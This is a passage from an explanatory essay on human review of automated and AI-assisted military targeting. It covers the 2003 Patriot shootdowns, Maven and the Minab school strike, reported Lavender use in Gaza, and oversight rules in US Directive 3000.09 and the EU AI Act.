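The British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains how several modest faults combined. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a Tornado descending to land could match them. The battery signalled the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler check that all coalition aircraft used.

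No answer could therefore mean an enemy missile, a broken transponder or a missing code, but the software counted it as a sign of a missile. The crew had little chance to tell these cases apart because their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and they reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the Army had understandably trained crews to engage early. CENTCOM found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

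The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake in the F/A-18 case. The published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The two batteries may have shared a weakness, in which case the second battery's report added little evidence to the first's.

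The causes went back years. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system. According to an Army briefing, officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skill needed to track everything else in the air (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

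### One in 20,000, or one in six

The two shootdowns can look extremely rare or alarmingly common, depending on what they are compared with. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the main campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so there was one shootdown for every 20,500 flights. But Hawley points out that US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, and two of these (18%) were friendly aircraft.

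Both figures are correct, but the second is the one that matters to an operator deciding whether to fire. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each of the nine enemy missiles, so even a tiny error rate meant that a large share of the apparent targets were false. A test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 95% chance of revealing no mistakes.

Investigations rarely count how often crews made the same kind of decision correctly. Over 1,000 airliners a week crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988, but the Vincennes investigation did not count how many times US crews had correctly identified one under pressure. Investigators can reconstruct how a failure unfolded, sometimes to the second, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone, and they seldom look for the same bad habits on days when nothing went wrong. Perhaps officers on Vincennes often passed on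 reports without checking them, and most of those reports were right.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which seems right for a system whose operators had learned to follow it. But the captain of the Vincennes had full control and used it to act against the data. More authority helps only if the person also has the time and information to use it well.

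### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding and managing targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. In 2024, CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws boxes around possible targets. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help users search the data and identify patterns.

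The system speeds up a process that involves many people. According to Defense One, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. Others match targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds (DefenseScoop).

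The US used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. According to CENTCOM figures cited in Vision of Humanity, the total was over 13,000 by 9 April, or about 320 a day.

These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target. One person approving all 1,000 on the first day would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty people on duty around the clock, dividing the targets among them, could have spent 29 minutes on each. Planners had probably reviewed many of the targets long before the war, which would remove the time pressure but create a different danger.

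### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, reportedly killing between 150 and 175 people, most of them children. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. A preliminary US investigation found that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to The New York Times (2026).

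Later reports describe evidence that was not used in the decision. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, says that satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Officials quoted in those reports also blamed excessive reliance on Maven. Some CENTCOM staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which builds the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, each side assumed that someone else was responsible for checking the age of the data.

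Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by contrast, cites sources who blame people and old data for the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time. Both this report and the complaint about Maven could be true if staff dismissed warnings in one program and expected another to catch the problem.

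None of these reports establishes that AI chose the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by September, and the US had not formally accepted responsibility, so the public can't settle the question. GZERO Media notes that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

The case shows why a longer review may not help. As Semafor explains, a reviewer who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt it, however long they looked. A recent satellite picture might have revealed the school in seconds. A target list could therefore show the date of the newest picture beside each entry and block approval if that picture is too old. A hard stop seems justified here because staff can click past a warning, as they apparently did in this case, and delaying a strike on a fixed building would usually do much less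 harm than a mistaken strike.

The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that Maven ranked targets by importance. Military importance is a sensible way to decide which targets to strike first, but a poor way to decide which to check first. If the software ordered checks by the score from the wildfire watch, an old entry beside a town might come near the top, even if it had little military value.

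### Lavender

The best-known claims about very short reviews concern Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described software that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind them.

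One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The check mainly confirmed that the target was a man, so it could reveal that the software had marked a woman, but not that it had confused a civilian with a militant of the same name.

The Israeli military denied this account, telling The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

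Outsiders can't check either account without the system's logs. They would need to know how many people on the list the army attacked, how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and how often the reviewer refused. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the army decided that an identification was wrong. Multiplying it by 37,000 does not give a number of deaths.

If the officer's numbers are right, the short reviews were partly a choice about how much certainty the army wanted, and not only a result of the number of targets. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes of a shift. Officers had other work, but the army could have required a five-minute check of each target, which would have taken five hours.

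### Time, evidence and freedom to refuse

Supporters argue that such software brings more information to each decision and frees staff for difficult cases. Drew Cukor, who led Maven in its early years, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS also cites an exercise in which a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000.

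These two claims are in tension. Suppose the old cell spent ten hours of staff time on each target, including 18 minutes (3%) on analysis. A cell with a hundredth of the staff and the same output has only six minutes per target, so even if the software gathers all the data, the time for analysis falls by two-thirds. With 200 people instead of 20, each target would get an hour of analysis, more than three times the original 18 minutes. Cukor's percentages were rough and may not describe that cell, but the software improves human judgement only if commanders use some of the saved time for analysis.

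The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that AI tools for targeting decisions can help commanders understand a situation, including the risk to civilians, but warns that a fast stream of recommendations may lead people to approve them without real thought. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

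The two systems can be compared on three conditions for a meaningful review:

| | Maven in the Iran war | Lavender in Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each review | Not disclosed | About 20 seconds, according to one officer |
| Access to the underlying intelligence | Many sources on one map, but the 2019 note about Minab was in another system | No duty to look at it, according to the officers; the army says analysts must examine each target |
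| Freedom to refuse | Policy leaves the selection to humans; no known refusal rate | Officers had to approve targets; no known refusal rate |

Neither supporters nor critics have shown how accurate the decisions are. Supporters have good evidence of speed, and critics have one detailed but disputed account of approvals given without real review. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A refusal rate alone would not show accuracy, just as a 93% approval rate doesn't show whether programmers read their agents' requests. The militaries could plant a few errors in target lists used in training, such as an old entry for a building that is now a clinic, and publish the share that reviewers catch.

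*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Strikes and civilian deaths rose after the military introduced it. But *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* (Bureau of AI) notes that US policy on strikes also changed and contributed to the rise, so the increase can't be attributed to the software.

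Freedom to refuse also depends on the consequences of refusing. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them and had learned to trust the software. An officer in an office reviewing a building as a possible target has far more freedom, unless superiors expect a certain number of targets a day.

### Rules on human judgement

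The main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires in its January 2023 version that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not define "appropriate", so the level of judgment required can vary with the weapon and the situation. People who authorise or operate these weapons must also follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

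The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Many such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot seem to fit this description, so the approval requirement may not apply to the kind of system involved in the 2003 shootdowns.

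Maven falls largely outside the Directive for a different reason. The Directive regulates weapons, and software that recommends a building to a planner is not a weapon. The missile that hits the building may be only semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. The laws of war and the military's own targeting procedures govern how carefully that person must choose. After Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

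The European Union's AI Act is more specific about oversight but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 covers high-risk civilian systems. Their design must let the people who oversee them:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

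A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. These are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

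A second check catches more errors when the two people judge separately. If each person misses 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both miss only 9%. If the second person accepts the first one's answer, the figure stays at 30%. The superior who approved the Vincennes captain's decision was in a similar position to that second person, because he had no data of his own.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. An organisation has to check whether that amendment is in force before relying on either date.

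Neither the Directive nor Article 14 limits how many decisions one person may make in an hour or sets a minimum time for each. Two trained people who each glance at a face for two seconds could formally meet the two-person rule, although a regulator might doubt that they had verified the identification.

The wildfire watch would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list includes software that prioritises the dispatch of firefighters. Article 14 would then require a display that lets the incident commander question and reject a recommendation, but the control room would have to work out for itself how many recommendations the commander can review. If an evacuation review takes ten minutes and the commander should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the limit is four reviews an hour, and a fifth should go to a deputy.
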